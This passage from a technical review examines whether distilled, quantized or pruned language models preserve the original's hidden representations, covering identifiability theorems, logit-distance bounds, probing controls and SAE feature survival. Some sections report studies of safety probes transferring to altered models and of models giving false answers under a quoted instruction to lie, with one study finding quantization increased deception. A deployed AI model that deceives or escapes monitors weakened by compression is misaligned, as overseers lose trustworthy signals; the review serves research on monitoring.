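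Different hidden states can give the same outputs. For example, if we double every hidden state and halve every token vector, no score changes. The scores also stay the same if we apply any invertible linear map to the hidden states, such as a rotation or a stretch, and change the token vectors to compensate. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved that, under one condition, the hidden states of two models with the same width and identical outputs can differ only by such a map.

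The condition, called diversity, is that the model uses all $m$ of its dimensions. Its hidden states must span the whole space, and so must the differences between its token vectors. This requires more tokens than dimensions, which is easy for a language model: GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and hidden states of roughly a thousand numbers. If one model satisfies diversity, then $p(y \mid x) = p'(y \mid x)$ for every text and token exactly when there is an invertible matrix $A$ with

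$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad g(y) - g(\tilde y) = A^{-\top}\big(g'(y) - g'(\tilde y)\big),$$

where $\tilde y$ is any fixed reference token.

The main step of the proof is short. When we divide one token's probability by another's, the denominators cancel:

$$\ln \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(\tilde y \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(y) - g(\tilde y)\big).$$

Every log ratio is therefore a linear function of the hidden state. Suppose $m$ tokens have linearly independent differences from $\tilde y$, and let $L$ be the matrix with those differences as its columns. Let $L'$ be the corresponding matrix for the second model. Since the two models assign equal probabilities, $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$, and inverting $L^\top$ gives $f(x) = L^{-\top} L'^\top f'(x)$.

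Under this theorem, a linear probe with weights $w$ on the first model gives the same readings as one with weights $A^\top w$ on the second, so a concept that is linearly decodable from one model is equally decodable from the other. *All or None* (2024) extends the theory to models that fail the diversity condition, and shows that linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none of them. The teacher's SAE is a fixed dictionary, so a tester would have to find $A$ and apply it before using the SAE on the student.

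If a teacher satisfies diversity, its log ratios vary in $m$ independent ways, so a narrower student, with fewer than $m$ numbers in its final hidden state, can't match its outputs exactly. Rounding or deleting weights also nearly always changes the probabilities a little. The theorem therefore matters for compressed models only if some version of it holds when outputs match approximately.

### When the outputs are only close

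KL divergence weights each token by the probability that the original model gives it, so it almost ignores errors on improbable tokens. The log ratios in the proof have no such weighting. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation of Large Language Models via Concrete Score Matching*, give a pair of score lists that shows the problem:

| Token | Score in model 1 | Probability | Score in model 2 | Probability |
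|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | −1 | 0.67% | 1 | 0.67% |
| second | −4 | 0.03% | −9 | 0.00003% |
| third | 4 | 99.3% | 6 | 99.3% |

The KL divergence between these distributions is only 0.002 nats, but the log ratio of the first token to the second is 3 in one model and 10 in the other, so the hidden states behind them could be far apart. The difference in log probabilities can even grow as the divergence shrinks. If one model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the other gives it 0.000001, the log probabilities differ by 6.9 and the KL divergence is about 0.006 nats. If the probabilities are instead one in a million and one in a trillion, the difference doubles to 13.8 while the divergence falls to 0.000013 nats.

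Language models give most tokens a low probability. In a sample of GPT-2's outputs, Kim and colleagues found that 0.0023% of the probabilities exceeded 0.01, which is about one token per position in a vocabulary of 50,000.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models' output distributions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their final hidden states are far from linearly related. In a two-dimensional example, five token vectors point outwards around a circle in the order A, B, C, D, E, and each text's hidden state points almost at its correct token. In a second model the order is A, C, E, B, D, and each hidden state has moved with its token. A linear map can rotate, stretch or flip the circle but can't reorder the points around it, so it can't turn one arrangement into the other. Both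 models still favour the same token for every text. Lengthening all the token vectors pushes that token's probability towards 1 in both models, so the KL divergence approaches zero while the hidden states stay the same.

The experiment compared the models' hidden states using mean canonical correlation (mean CCA), which finds pairs of directions, one in each model, whose readings correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. A score of 1 means that the hidden states are linear transformations of each other. As the token vectors grew from length 3 to length 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

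The models in the proof weren't trained, so the theorem shows only that the effect is possible. The same paper looked for it in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two training runs ended with almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) and a mean CCA of 0.55. In one, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other it lay between cars and horses. This is the reshuffling from the proof, but the two models' outputs were about 1.1 nats apart. Because their predictions differed this much, they don't show that models with *close* outputs can have different representations.

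Other evidence suggests that training often avoids the worst case. On synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations, and *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* found that retrained models approach linear equivalence as capacity and data grow. Language models can still be a hard case when they give very confident answers. *Do We Really Need Multimodal Emotion Language Models Larger Than 1B Parameters?* (2026) compared separately trained emotion-recognition models with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. Their outputs were nearly identical, but their final hidden states were organised differently. The larger model put 98% of its probability on one token, which leaves a student model little else to learn from.

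### Comparing scores instead of probabilities

If errors on improbable tokens are the problem, an obvious remedy is to count every token equally. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, do this with the logit distance,

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{y} \big(u_y(x) - u'_y(x)\big)^2,$$

where $u_y(x)$ is the logit of token $y$, shifted so that the scores for each text average zero. (Adding a constant to every score changes no probability, so the distance should ignore it.) The two models in the three-token example are 5.7 apart by this measure.

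A small logit distance does guarantee similar final hidden states:

$$\text{mean CCA} \;\geq\; 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}.$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the smallest variance of the original model's logits among the $m$ directions in which they vary. If some part of the hidden state barely affects any logit, $\mu_m$ is tiny and the bound is weak.

They also prove a bound for concepts. Suppose that a linear probe on the teacher recovers the probabilities $p_h$ of a concept's values exactly. Then the best linear probe on the student satisfies

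$$\min_{W',\,b'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_h \,\|\, \mathrm{softmax}(W'^\top f' + b')\big) \;\leq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert B \rVert^2\, d_{\text{logit}}^2,$$

with the divergence averaged over texts. The matrix $B$ expresses the teacher's probe as a combination of token vectors. A probe for French might add up the scores of French words and subtract those of English ones. The same sum works on the student, and if the student's scores are close to the teacher's, so is the result. $\lVert B \rVert$ is the most by which this combination can magnify an error, so it is large for a concept that depends on delicate differences between scores. The guarantee covers a probe fitted to the student, and a monitor that keeps its old weights gets no such protection.

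KL divergence can bound the logit distance only if no probability is ever too small. If both models give every token a probability of at least $\tau$ (and $\tau$ is below one third), then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\leq\; \frac{4 \ln(\tau)^2}{\tau}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the lowest probability can't exceed 1/50,000, or 0.00002. The logarithm of that is −10.8, and its square is about 117, so the factor is at least 4 × 117 / 0.00002, or about 23 million. The factor is this small only if the model gives every token the same probability. If the least likely token has a probability of one in a billion, the factor is about 1.7 trillion.

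The limit on probabilities already keeps the squared distance below $k \ln(\tau)^2$, where $k$ is the number of tokens, whatever the KL divergence is. The KL bound improves on this only when the divergence is below $k\tau/4$, which is 0.0000125 nats in the one-in-a-billion case. The best of Sarkar and Deka's Pythia students ended with a divergence of 0.586 nats from its teacher, about 47,000 times that threshold. A better proof couldn't tighten the bound much, because Nielsen and colleagues give examples in which the distance grows almost as fast as the bound allows.

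### Students trained on probabilities and on scores

The 2026 paper then tested whether the choice of loss matters in practice. The researchers trained five teachers on each of three datasets. From each teacher, they trained five students with each of three losses: KL divergence, the squared logit distance (L2), and the sum of absolute logit differences (L1).

- Synth consists of points on a plane, arranged in spirals and divided into seven classes. The final hidden state has two numbers.
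- CIFAR-100 consists of small photographs in 100 classes, with a hidden state of 50 numbers. The students were smaller networks than the teacher.
- SUB consists of generated pictures of 33 bird species. Each picture also has one of 33 altered attributes, such as the colour of the crest. The hidden state has ten numbers.

On SUB, the researchers trained the teachers to predict both species and attribute, then trained the students to match only the species outputs. They used linear probes to test whether the attribute was still decodable. The table gives averages on test data.

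| Dataset | Model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Mean CCA with teacher | KL from teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synth | teacher | 0.999 | – | – | – |
| | KL student | 0.999 | – | 0.58 | 0.046 |
| | L1 student | 0.999 | – | 0.999 | 0.006 |
| | L2 student | 0.999 | – | 0.999 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-100 | teacher | 0.54 | – | – | – |
| | KL student | 0.48 | – | 0.52 | 1.29 |
| | L1 student | 0.49 | – | 0.77 | 1.33 |
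| | L2 student | 0.49 | – | 0.76 | 1.32 |
| SUB | teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – | – |
| | KL student | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.645 |
| | L1 student | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.151 |
| | L2 student | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.173 |

On SUB, the KL students named the species slightly more accurately than their teachers, but probes recovered the attribute only 6% of the time, compared with 3% (1 in 33) for guessing. Probes on the L1 students came within 17 percentage points of those on the teachers. A comparison based only on label accuracy would have favoured the KL students.

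The KL students lost information about the attributes because their training loss did little to encourage keeping it, not because their hidden states were too narrow. When the researchers varied the width of the SUB students' hidden states from two numbers to ten, the KL students matched the teacher's label accuracy with only three, and widening them further hardly improved concept accuracy. The L1 and L2 students needed at least six numbers to match the teacher's label accuracy, and their concept accuracy rose considerably with width.

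As the final column shows, the KL students on Synth and SUB ended further from their teachers in KL divergence than the students trained on logits. On SUB their divergence was roughly four times as large. All the students had the same architecture, so the KL students could have reached a lower divergence than they did. Poor optimisation may explain part of the difference in concept accuracy. Overfitting may too, because these are test figures and the KL students may have done better on their training data.

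The weighting that makes KL divergence a poor guide to hidden states also makes KL training slow to correct them, so poor optimisation isn't an entirely separate explanation. During KL training, the gradient on a token's logit equals the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities. For the second token in the three-token example, that difference is about 0.0003, although the logit is several units off. A squared loss on the logits would give a gradient proportional to the logit's error.

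CIFAR-100 is the fairest comparison, because the KL students there ended slightly closer to their teachers in KL divergence than the other students did, but still had a much lower mean CCA (0.52 against 0.77). This is decent evidence that the loss affects the representation and not only how far training gets. But none of these students got very close to its teacher (the KL divergence was about 1.3 nats), so the experiment doesn't test the theorem's extreme case either.

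Losses like those on SUB should not be expected for every concept. A bird's crest colour hardly matters for naming its species once the picture is clear, so a student trained on KL divergence can match its teacher closely without representing it. Whether a text is French largely determines which tokens are likely to come next, so a language model that didn't represent this would have a much higher KL divergence. Sarkar and Deka's students, also trained on KL, did keep such broad concepts decodable. The concepts most at risk are those that affect the output rarely or only slightly. For example, if a student lacks the legal-formula feature and is 3 nats off after every "par ces motifs", but the phrase occurs once in 10,000 tokens, this adds only 0.0003 nats to the average.

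### Earlier layers and larger models

All these guarantees concern the final hidden state, while interpretability researchers often probe the middle of a network. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, prove a result for earlier layers. If two training runs of the same model both reach the best possible loss, and the best outputs are unique, then their hidden states at an earlier layer agree up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

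$$\epsilon = c\,\Delta\sqrt{2L + L^2}.$$

$L$ measures how much the layers above distort distances, and $c$ and $\Delta$ are constants that don't depend on the model. The error grows quickly with distortion. The square root is 0.14 at 1% distortion and 0.46 at 10%. Nelson and colleagues say that the distortion is difficult to measure in practice. The result also compares retrainings of one model, so it doesn't cover a teacher and a smaller student.

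The experiments are also far removed from language models. A SUB student is tiny, with ten numbers in its hidden state and 33 labels, so it had very little space to represent both the attributes and the species. The 2026 paper leaves language models to future work. Kim and colleagues have already distilled language models of up to 9 billion parameters by matching differences between logits, and report better results than with losses that match probabilities. But they aimed to improve task performance, and better answers don't establish that the student's hidden states are closer to the teacher's.

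Matching every logit may also have a drawback in language models. Most of a 50,000-token vocabulary is irrelevant at any position, and the teacher's scores for those tokens may be partly noise. A narrow student trained to reproduce all of them could waste capacity it needs for the likely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, and Kim and colleagues' loss allows different weights for different tokens.

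Quantized and pruned models are more likely than students to keep the original's internal representations, although the theorem offers them no stronger guarantee. They start as copies of the original, so their hidden states are unlikely to be completely rearranged unless the compression is severe or further training follows it. A tester can also compute the logit distance from the same two sets of outputs as the KL divergence. If the logit distance is large but the KL divergence is small, that would mean the scores of improbable tokens have changed and the hidden states need checking directly.

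## Probing experiments: which broad concepts stay decodable

Of the methods that check hidden states directly, linear probes take the least compute. When researchers fit them to compressed models, broad concepts are usually about as easy to decode as in the original. This is weaker evidence of preservation than it seems, because some of these tests would have given the same result after severe damage, and many lack the controls that would show what information the probes use.

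### Six concepts in three students

Sarkar and Deka fitted probes to Pythia-410M, the teacher in their distillation experiment, and to three of its students, of width 1,024, 768 and 128. They tested six concepts: whether a passage is a question, is in French, contains code, is about sports, is a legal text or is a medical text. Following the procedure described earlier, they fitted a new probe to each model's averaged layer-12 states on 3,200 passages per concept and tested it on 800 more. The passages came from The Pile, a large public collection of training text. The first four columns of figures are the accuracies they report, in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

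| Concept | Teacher | Width 1,024 | Width 768 | Width 128 | Change at width 128 | 95% margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 74.0 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 75.0 | +1.0 | ±4.3 |
| French | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.9 | −0.5 | ±0.9 |
| Code | 84.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 | 86.9 | +2.9 | ±3.5 |
| Sports | 96.5 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 94.1 | −2.4 | ±2.1 |
| Legal | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 | 97.4 | −0.4 | ±1.5 |
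| Medical | 97.6 | 97.4 | 97.5 | 97.1 | −0.5 | ±1.6 |

At width 128, accuracy moved by 1.27 points on average, ignoring direction. The gains and losses almost exactly cancel.

The text describes this student as an 81-fold compression, but the table of student architectures gives 23-fold. The table is right for the whole model, since 405 million parameters divided by 18 million is 22.5. The text may have excluded the token embeddings (about 13 million parameters) from the student's total but not the teacher's, which would give a figure near 81.

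Sarkar and Deka count 88% of the teacher's features as lost in this student. They call the contrast a "granularity mismatch". In their explanation, enough of the many features behind each broad domain remain for a probe to work, while the student's extra loss is the sum of thousands of tiny contributions from the narrow features it dropped. They list the coarseness of their probes as a limitation and say the explanation still needs to be verified feature by feature.

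### Sampling noise

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ passages has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the teacher's 84.0% on code this is $\sqrt{0.84 \times 0.16/800}$, or 1.3 points, and for the narrow student's 86.9% it is 1.2 points. The difference between the two has a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95% margin of about 3.5 points. The gain on code, 23 passages out of 800, falls inside that margin, as do four of the other five changes. Chance can therefore explain nearly all of the shifts, though Sarkar and Deka suggest that they reflect "capacity reallocation under pressure".

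Only the drop on sports exceeds its margin, at 2.3 standard errors. If the six changes were independent and due only to noise, the probability of at least one that large would be about 13%. The biggest change in the table, a gain of 3.1 points on questions, occurs in the student that is as wide as the teacher, so a lack of width can't have caused it.

These margins treat the two accuracies as independent. If Sarkar and Deka tested every model on the same 800 passages, the probes would tend to fail on the same ones, and the true margins would be narrower. Counting the passages on which two probes disagree would show by how much. The margins also leave out the noise from the choice of training passages, which would widen them.

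The gain on code may be due to smaller probes overfitting less, rather than to chance or reallocation. A probe on the teacher has 1,024 weights to fit from 3,200 passages, while a probe on the narrowest student has only 128. All three probes with 768 or more weights scored about 84%.

### How a probe can miss the loss of most features

Suppose that 100 features support the concept "medical text". They are independent and equally informative, and each one alone separates medical passages from others by one standard deviation. If a probe adds up $n$ of them, the distance between the two classes grows in proportion to $n$ but the spread within each class grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The classes are therefore $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of each class and a threshold halfway between them,

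$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With all 100 features, the separation is 10 standard deviations and the accuracy is practically 100%. If compression removes 88 of them, the separation falls to $\sqrt{12}$, about 3.5, and the accuracy is still 96%. Most testers would call that concept preserved.

But this can't be the whole explanation of Sarkar and Deka's results, because their teacher didn't start at 100%. Its accuracy of 97.6% on medical text corresponds to a separation of about 4 standard deviations. Losing 88% of equally informative, independent features would reduce the separation to about 1.4 and the accuracy to 75%, but the narrow student scored 97.1%.

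At least one of the assumptions must therefore be wrong. Some features may be more informative than others. If 12 features each separate the classes by one standard deviation and the other 88 by a tenth of one, the best possible probe scores 96.4% with all 100 features and 95.8% with only the top 12. Sarkar and Deka give this explanation, and it matches the small changes they found. The features may also be redundant, so that losing one has little effect while similar ones remain. Or wrong labels may have lowered the teacher's measured accuracy when the classes were in fact much further apart.

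It is also possible that the student lost fewer than 88% of the features. That figure comes from a formula and an SAE, and the probes can't confirm it because their accuracies would be much the same if the student had kept nearly all of them.

### Missing controls

Sarkar and Deka compare their student models with the teacher and with guessing. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a study of how to detect benchmark questions in training data, probing researchers agree on a stricter standard, that accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. At least three controls would help here.

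One baseline for probing experiments is an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fitted probes for the sentiment of film reviews to the averaged hidden states of BERT, an older language model, and to those of 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but a statistical test could not distinguish their results from those of the random copies at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a passage roughly reflects how often each word appears, and a review's words reveal a lot about its sentiment.

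The results were different for other properties. Probes identified each word's part of speech more accurately from the middle layers of the trained model than from those of the random ones. In another experiment, the researchers probed Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of named places, keeping the trained word embeddings and randomising every layer above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and a probe after the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did better than that, so training those layers had added something, but much of what the probe found was already in the embeddings.

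For a student of width 128, the equivalent control is an untrained network of the same shape. If that scored 95% on French, the student's 98.9% would be much less impressive. Another useful comparison would be a small model trained on ordinary text without a teacher. If it also learned to recognise French, as it probably would, the student's score wouldn't be evidence that anything had passed from teacher to student.

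A second control replaces the layer-12 states with averaged word embeddings or word counts. *No Training Required* (2019) found that much of the power of sentence representations comes from pretrained word embeddings, which even random encoders can exploit. Trained encoders did better only on some of the more intricate probing tasks. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests. The probes scored above 98% on data like their training data, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored above 95% in most cases. The researchers then made the malicious requests harmless while keeping their phrasing, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". On one such set, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B correctly classified only 21% of the harmless versions, because it had learned the phrasing of the requests more than their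 harmfulness.

Several of Sarkar and Deka's concepts are likely to have the same weakness. Common French words identify a text as French, and words like "plaintiff" and "patient" identify many legal and medical texts.

The third control measures how much the probe learns by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels have no pattern, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech, a linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

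Ranking two sets of hidden states by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer. A teacher and a narrow student could differ in the same way, since a probe with 1,024 weights can memorise more than one with 128.

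*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because "love" must be either always a noun or always a verb in them, and the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser. Control tasks therefore imitate linguistic tasks poorly, since context matters in linguistic tasks. The method in *Excess Separability* uses both a randomised-label task and the strongest classifier that the researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. The surface classifier is probably the more informative of the two for concepts that belong to a whole passage.

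### Fitting a new probe or reusing the old one

Sarkar and Deka had to fit new probes for the narrower students, because a probe with 1,024 weights can't be applied to a vector of 128 numbers. A refitted probe shows that the information is still linearly decodable from the hidden state. A probe transferred unchanged also tests whether the information is still encoded in the same direction. To approximate a transfer test on a narrower student, a tester could use unlabelled text to learn a linear map from the student's states to the teacher's, then apply the teacher's probe to the mapped states.

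Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, compared the two kinds of probe on models of equal size. He trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to versions of those models that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning text written by its larger R1 model. This form of distillation doesn't shrink the model, so the experiment tests whether probes still work after retraining, not after compression.

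The training prompts included pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words alone didn't show whether a prompt was unsafe. Tsatsos measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen unsafe prompt above a randomly chosen safe one. The probes had an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. Transferring the probes changed the AUC by between −0.011 and +0.010.

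The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. In a simple model where each class is a round cloud of points, a transferred probe keeps a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes after a rotation by an angle $\theta$, or 87% at 30 degrees. That would lower an AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. The transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly fitted ones achieved, possibly because part of the rotation was in directions the probes don't use. Tsatsos also built 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, and most rotated by similar amounts.

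However, a stable AUC doesn't guarantee a stable false-alarm rate. The original probes raised false alarms on 29% to 42% of a separate set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes with the same threshold raised them on 38% to 68%. This can happen when many scores move across the old threshold but keep their ranking, as in Varshney's artificial example from the discussion of monitoring.

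Tests on models at reduced precision are rarer. *NeuroFilter* (2026) used probes to detect attempts to extract private information from AI agents, and found them about equally accurate at 4, 8 and 16 bits. Accurate probes therefore exist at each precision, but the result doesn't show whether a probe fitted at 16 bits also works at 4. *NeuroFilter* also moved probes unchanged from Qwen 2.5 7B to its instruction-tuned version, and accuracy fell at most layers, so probes may not transfer well even between closely related models.

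Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, transferred probes only between 32-bit and two 16-bit formats, which loses far less precision than 4-bit quantization. For identical prompts, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points. However, Khatri found that the change in accuracy understated how many individual verdicts changed by a factor of two to nine. If five verdicts change from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though ten verdicts have changed.

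Far more verdicts changed once the models generated their own text. Rounding differences occasionally changed a token, after which the two runs were processing different words. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% where the generated tokens still matched. Since 4-bit rounding is much coarser, a quantized model's text will probably diverge sooner. To measure changes in the hidden states, a tester should therefore give both models identical text.

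### Truth probes and instructed lies

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive*, tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models quantized to 4 and 2 bits. They asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" were true or false. They preceded each question with an honest, neutral or deceptive instruction, for example "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies." They also tested five rewordings of each of the three instructions.

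They also fitted a truth probe at every layer to the hidden state just before the answer. The statements covered six topics. They trained each probe on five and tested it on the sixth, so memorising a topic's vocabulary wouldn't be enough. True and false statements mostly had the same sentence structure, so this test is better controlled than separating French from English.

Probes on the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B were almost perfectly accurate for both the original and a 4-bit version, regardless of the instruction. The deceptive instructions still often led the models to give false answers. Fu and colleagues conclude that quantized models retain "internally truthful representations" but are "very susceptible" to misleading prompts.

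The first half of that conclusion is reasonable at 4 bits, but the second half could suggest that quantization causes the false answers, which their results don't support. They report that deceptive prompts led the models to give false answers at full precision, 4 bits and 2 bits, and they leave the effect of quantization on this susceptibility to future work. The prompts also explicitly told the models to lie, so the false answers partly reflect instruction-following.

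Quantization did cause false answers in a different part of the study, where nobody asked for lies. With a plain prompt, the original Llama 3.1 8B judged 97.2% of affirmative statements and 93.2% of negated ones correctly. The two 4-bit versions stayed within about two points of this. One 2-bit version fell to 85.1% and 92.0%, and the other to 68.5% and 49.4%. (The text describes the latter as the better of the two, but the table shows the opposite.)

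Near-perfect probe accuracy may also hide some damage, because a probe can remain almost always right while true and false statements become less separated. Fu and colleagues measured this separation by dividing the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group. On this measure, the original Llama model separated the two groups better than its quantized versions did.

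*Jagged Robustness* (2026) measured how often a model was deceptive at 16 bits and again after quantization. Deception increased significantly at 4 bits, although the model still followed ordinary instructions well. Quantization may therefore increase deception in some models. The study used no probes, so it doesn't show whether the model's representation of the truth also changed.

### Harder probes

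A better test would choose concepts that a damaged model is likely to lose. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) restricted every weight in 186 linear layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B to three values (minus one, zero and plus one, times a scale). They left the token embeddings, about a third of the model's parameters, at 16 bits. They converted the weights during further training on 72.4 million tokens, so the model could partly adapt to the coarser values. They fitted a probe to predict the correct answer to questions from MMLU, a four-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They trained the probe on 8,000 questions and tested it on 14,042, which brings the sampling error below half a point.

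The probe's accuracy was 43.8% on the original model and 26.2% on the compressed model, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Although the answers could hardly be decoded with this probe, the compressed model's hidden states hadn't collapsed into a few directions. Their effective rank (a measure of how many directions they use) was 602, compared with 558 in the original.

Malik and colleagues interpret this as a loss of specialist knowledge. However, the exam labels its options A to D, and a model might still favour the right answer but no longer connect it to its letter. Before a later round of fine-tuning, the compressed model answered "A" to 98.6% of the questions. When the researchers scored the text of each option instead of its letter, the original model got 27.0% and the compressed model 27.3%, so by that measure the original had little knowledge to lose. The researchers also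 say that the short retraining may be partly responsible, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using three values.

Another way to make a probe harder is to ask about single tokens. Consider a feature that fires at strength 1 on three tokens of a 500-token passage, such as the French legal formula "par ces motifs". In the earlier example with randomly arranged features, interference had a typical size of 0.46 in a model of width 1,024 and 1.3 at width 128. If the interference is independent from token to token, a probe that reads along the feature's direction would have roughly these accuracies:

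| What the probe reads | Width 1,024 | Width 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the passage | 56% | 52% |
| Single token | 86% | 65% |

The averaged probe does little better than guessing on either model, so it could hardly reveal the damage, but the token-level probe shows it clearly. The exact numbers don't matter much, because real features aren't arranged at random and a fitted probe could partly correct for interference. A tester would also need to report how many false alarms a probe gives when the formula is as rare as it is in real text. If the formula occurs once in 10,000 tokens, a probe that wrongly fires on 5% of other tokens gives about 500 false alarms for each real case.

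In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training*, chanind-goodfire, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested a parallel case by reducing the precision used to train SAEs while leaving the language models unchanged. One change was to store the optimizer's running averages, which control how each weight is updated, at 8 bits. This led to no significant loss in performance on a standard benchmark of 113 probing tasks. On Gemma-2-2b, the average AUC fell by 0.0027, less than the spread of 0.0056 between full-precision runs that differed only in their random seed.

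The SAEs' reconstruction error on the tokens at the start of each sequence was 23 times higher with the 8-bit method than at full precision. These tokens have unusually large hidden states, but they make up a fraction of a percent of the text, so they hardly affect an average. The SAEs were not trained on such tokens, which makes this a deliberately severe test, and a different rounding method removed most of the added error. Nobody could have found the problem, or checked the fix, from the 113 probing scores.

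## Tracking individual features through a fixed dictionary

A linear probe gives one score for a whole concept. A tester can find out which features compression has changed by reading the original and compressed models with the same dictionary and comparing the readings one feature at a time. Duan did this for two quantized models. At 6 bits, 38% of the tested features in one model and 49% in the other no longer followed the original closely. At 4 bits, the share was above 85% in both models. Duan also concludes that perplexity can miss this damage, but that conclusion rests mainly on Gemma-2-2B, whose perplexity was already far too high before quantization.

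### One number per feature

The tester feeds exactly the same tokens to the original and the compressed model and collects both sets of hidden states at one layer. The original's SAE then encodes both sets, with no retraining. Every dictionary entry now has two lists of activations, one from each model, and the tester computes the Pearson correlation between them. If $u_t$ is how far the original's activation on token $t$ lies from its own mean, and $v_t$ is the same for the compressed model, the correlation for feature $j$ is

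$$c_j = \frac{\sum_t u_t v_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t u_t^2 \cdot \sum_t v_t^2}}.$$

Here is a made-up feature on eight tokens:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Compressed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The squared deviations from the mean add up to 16 for the original and 4 for the compressed model, and the products of the deviations add up to 6. The correlation is therefore 6/√(16 × 4), or 0.75. In the compressed model, the feature still fires most strongly on token 3, but it misses token 8 and fires wrongly on token 5. Those two mistakes cause the whole loss, because the general halving of the feature's strength doesn't affect the correlation.

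Duan classes a feature as surviving if its correlation is above 0.9, degraded if it is from 0.5 to 0.9, and damaged if it is below 0.5. The feature in the table would count as degraded.

The two models were Pythia-70M, read at the fifth of its six layers, and Gemma-2-2B, read near the middle. Both had published SAEs, with 32,768 entries for Pythia and 16,384 for Gemma. The text was WikiText-2, a collection of English Wikipedia articles, with about 200,000 tokens for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. Duan rounded the weights of the attention and MLP parts and left the token embeddings unchanged.

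The percentages cover only features that fire on more than one token in 1,000 in the original model. That leaves 5,688 features for Pythia and 7,144 for Gemma, or 17% and 44% of the dictionaries. A limit like this is sensible because a correlation based on a handful of firings would be mostly noise, but it removes the narrowest features from the test. For example, the feature for "par ces motifs" would be excluded if it fired once in 10,000 tokens, even on French text. The results therefore provide little evidence about the rare features that a student with limited capacity should lose first.

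Within those limits, the measurement is stable. Comparing the original Pythia with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every feature, and survival at 6 bits ranged from 63.0% to 64.4% across three random samples of the text.

### Survival from 8 bits to 4

The table gives the change in perplexity and the percentages of features that survived or were damaged. The remainder were degraded.

| Bits | Pythia: perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
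|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3 | 0.0 | +2.6% | 99.1 | 0.0 |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3 | 0.0 | −5.6% | 81.3 | 0.0 |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4 | 1.0 | +4.0% | 51.3 | 0.0 |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0 | 12.6 | +17.7% | 27.7 | 5.9 |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5 | 37.7 | +46.1% | 12.4 | 54.7 |

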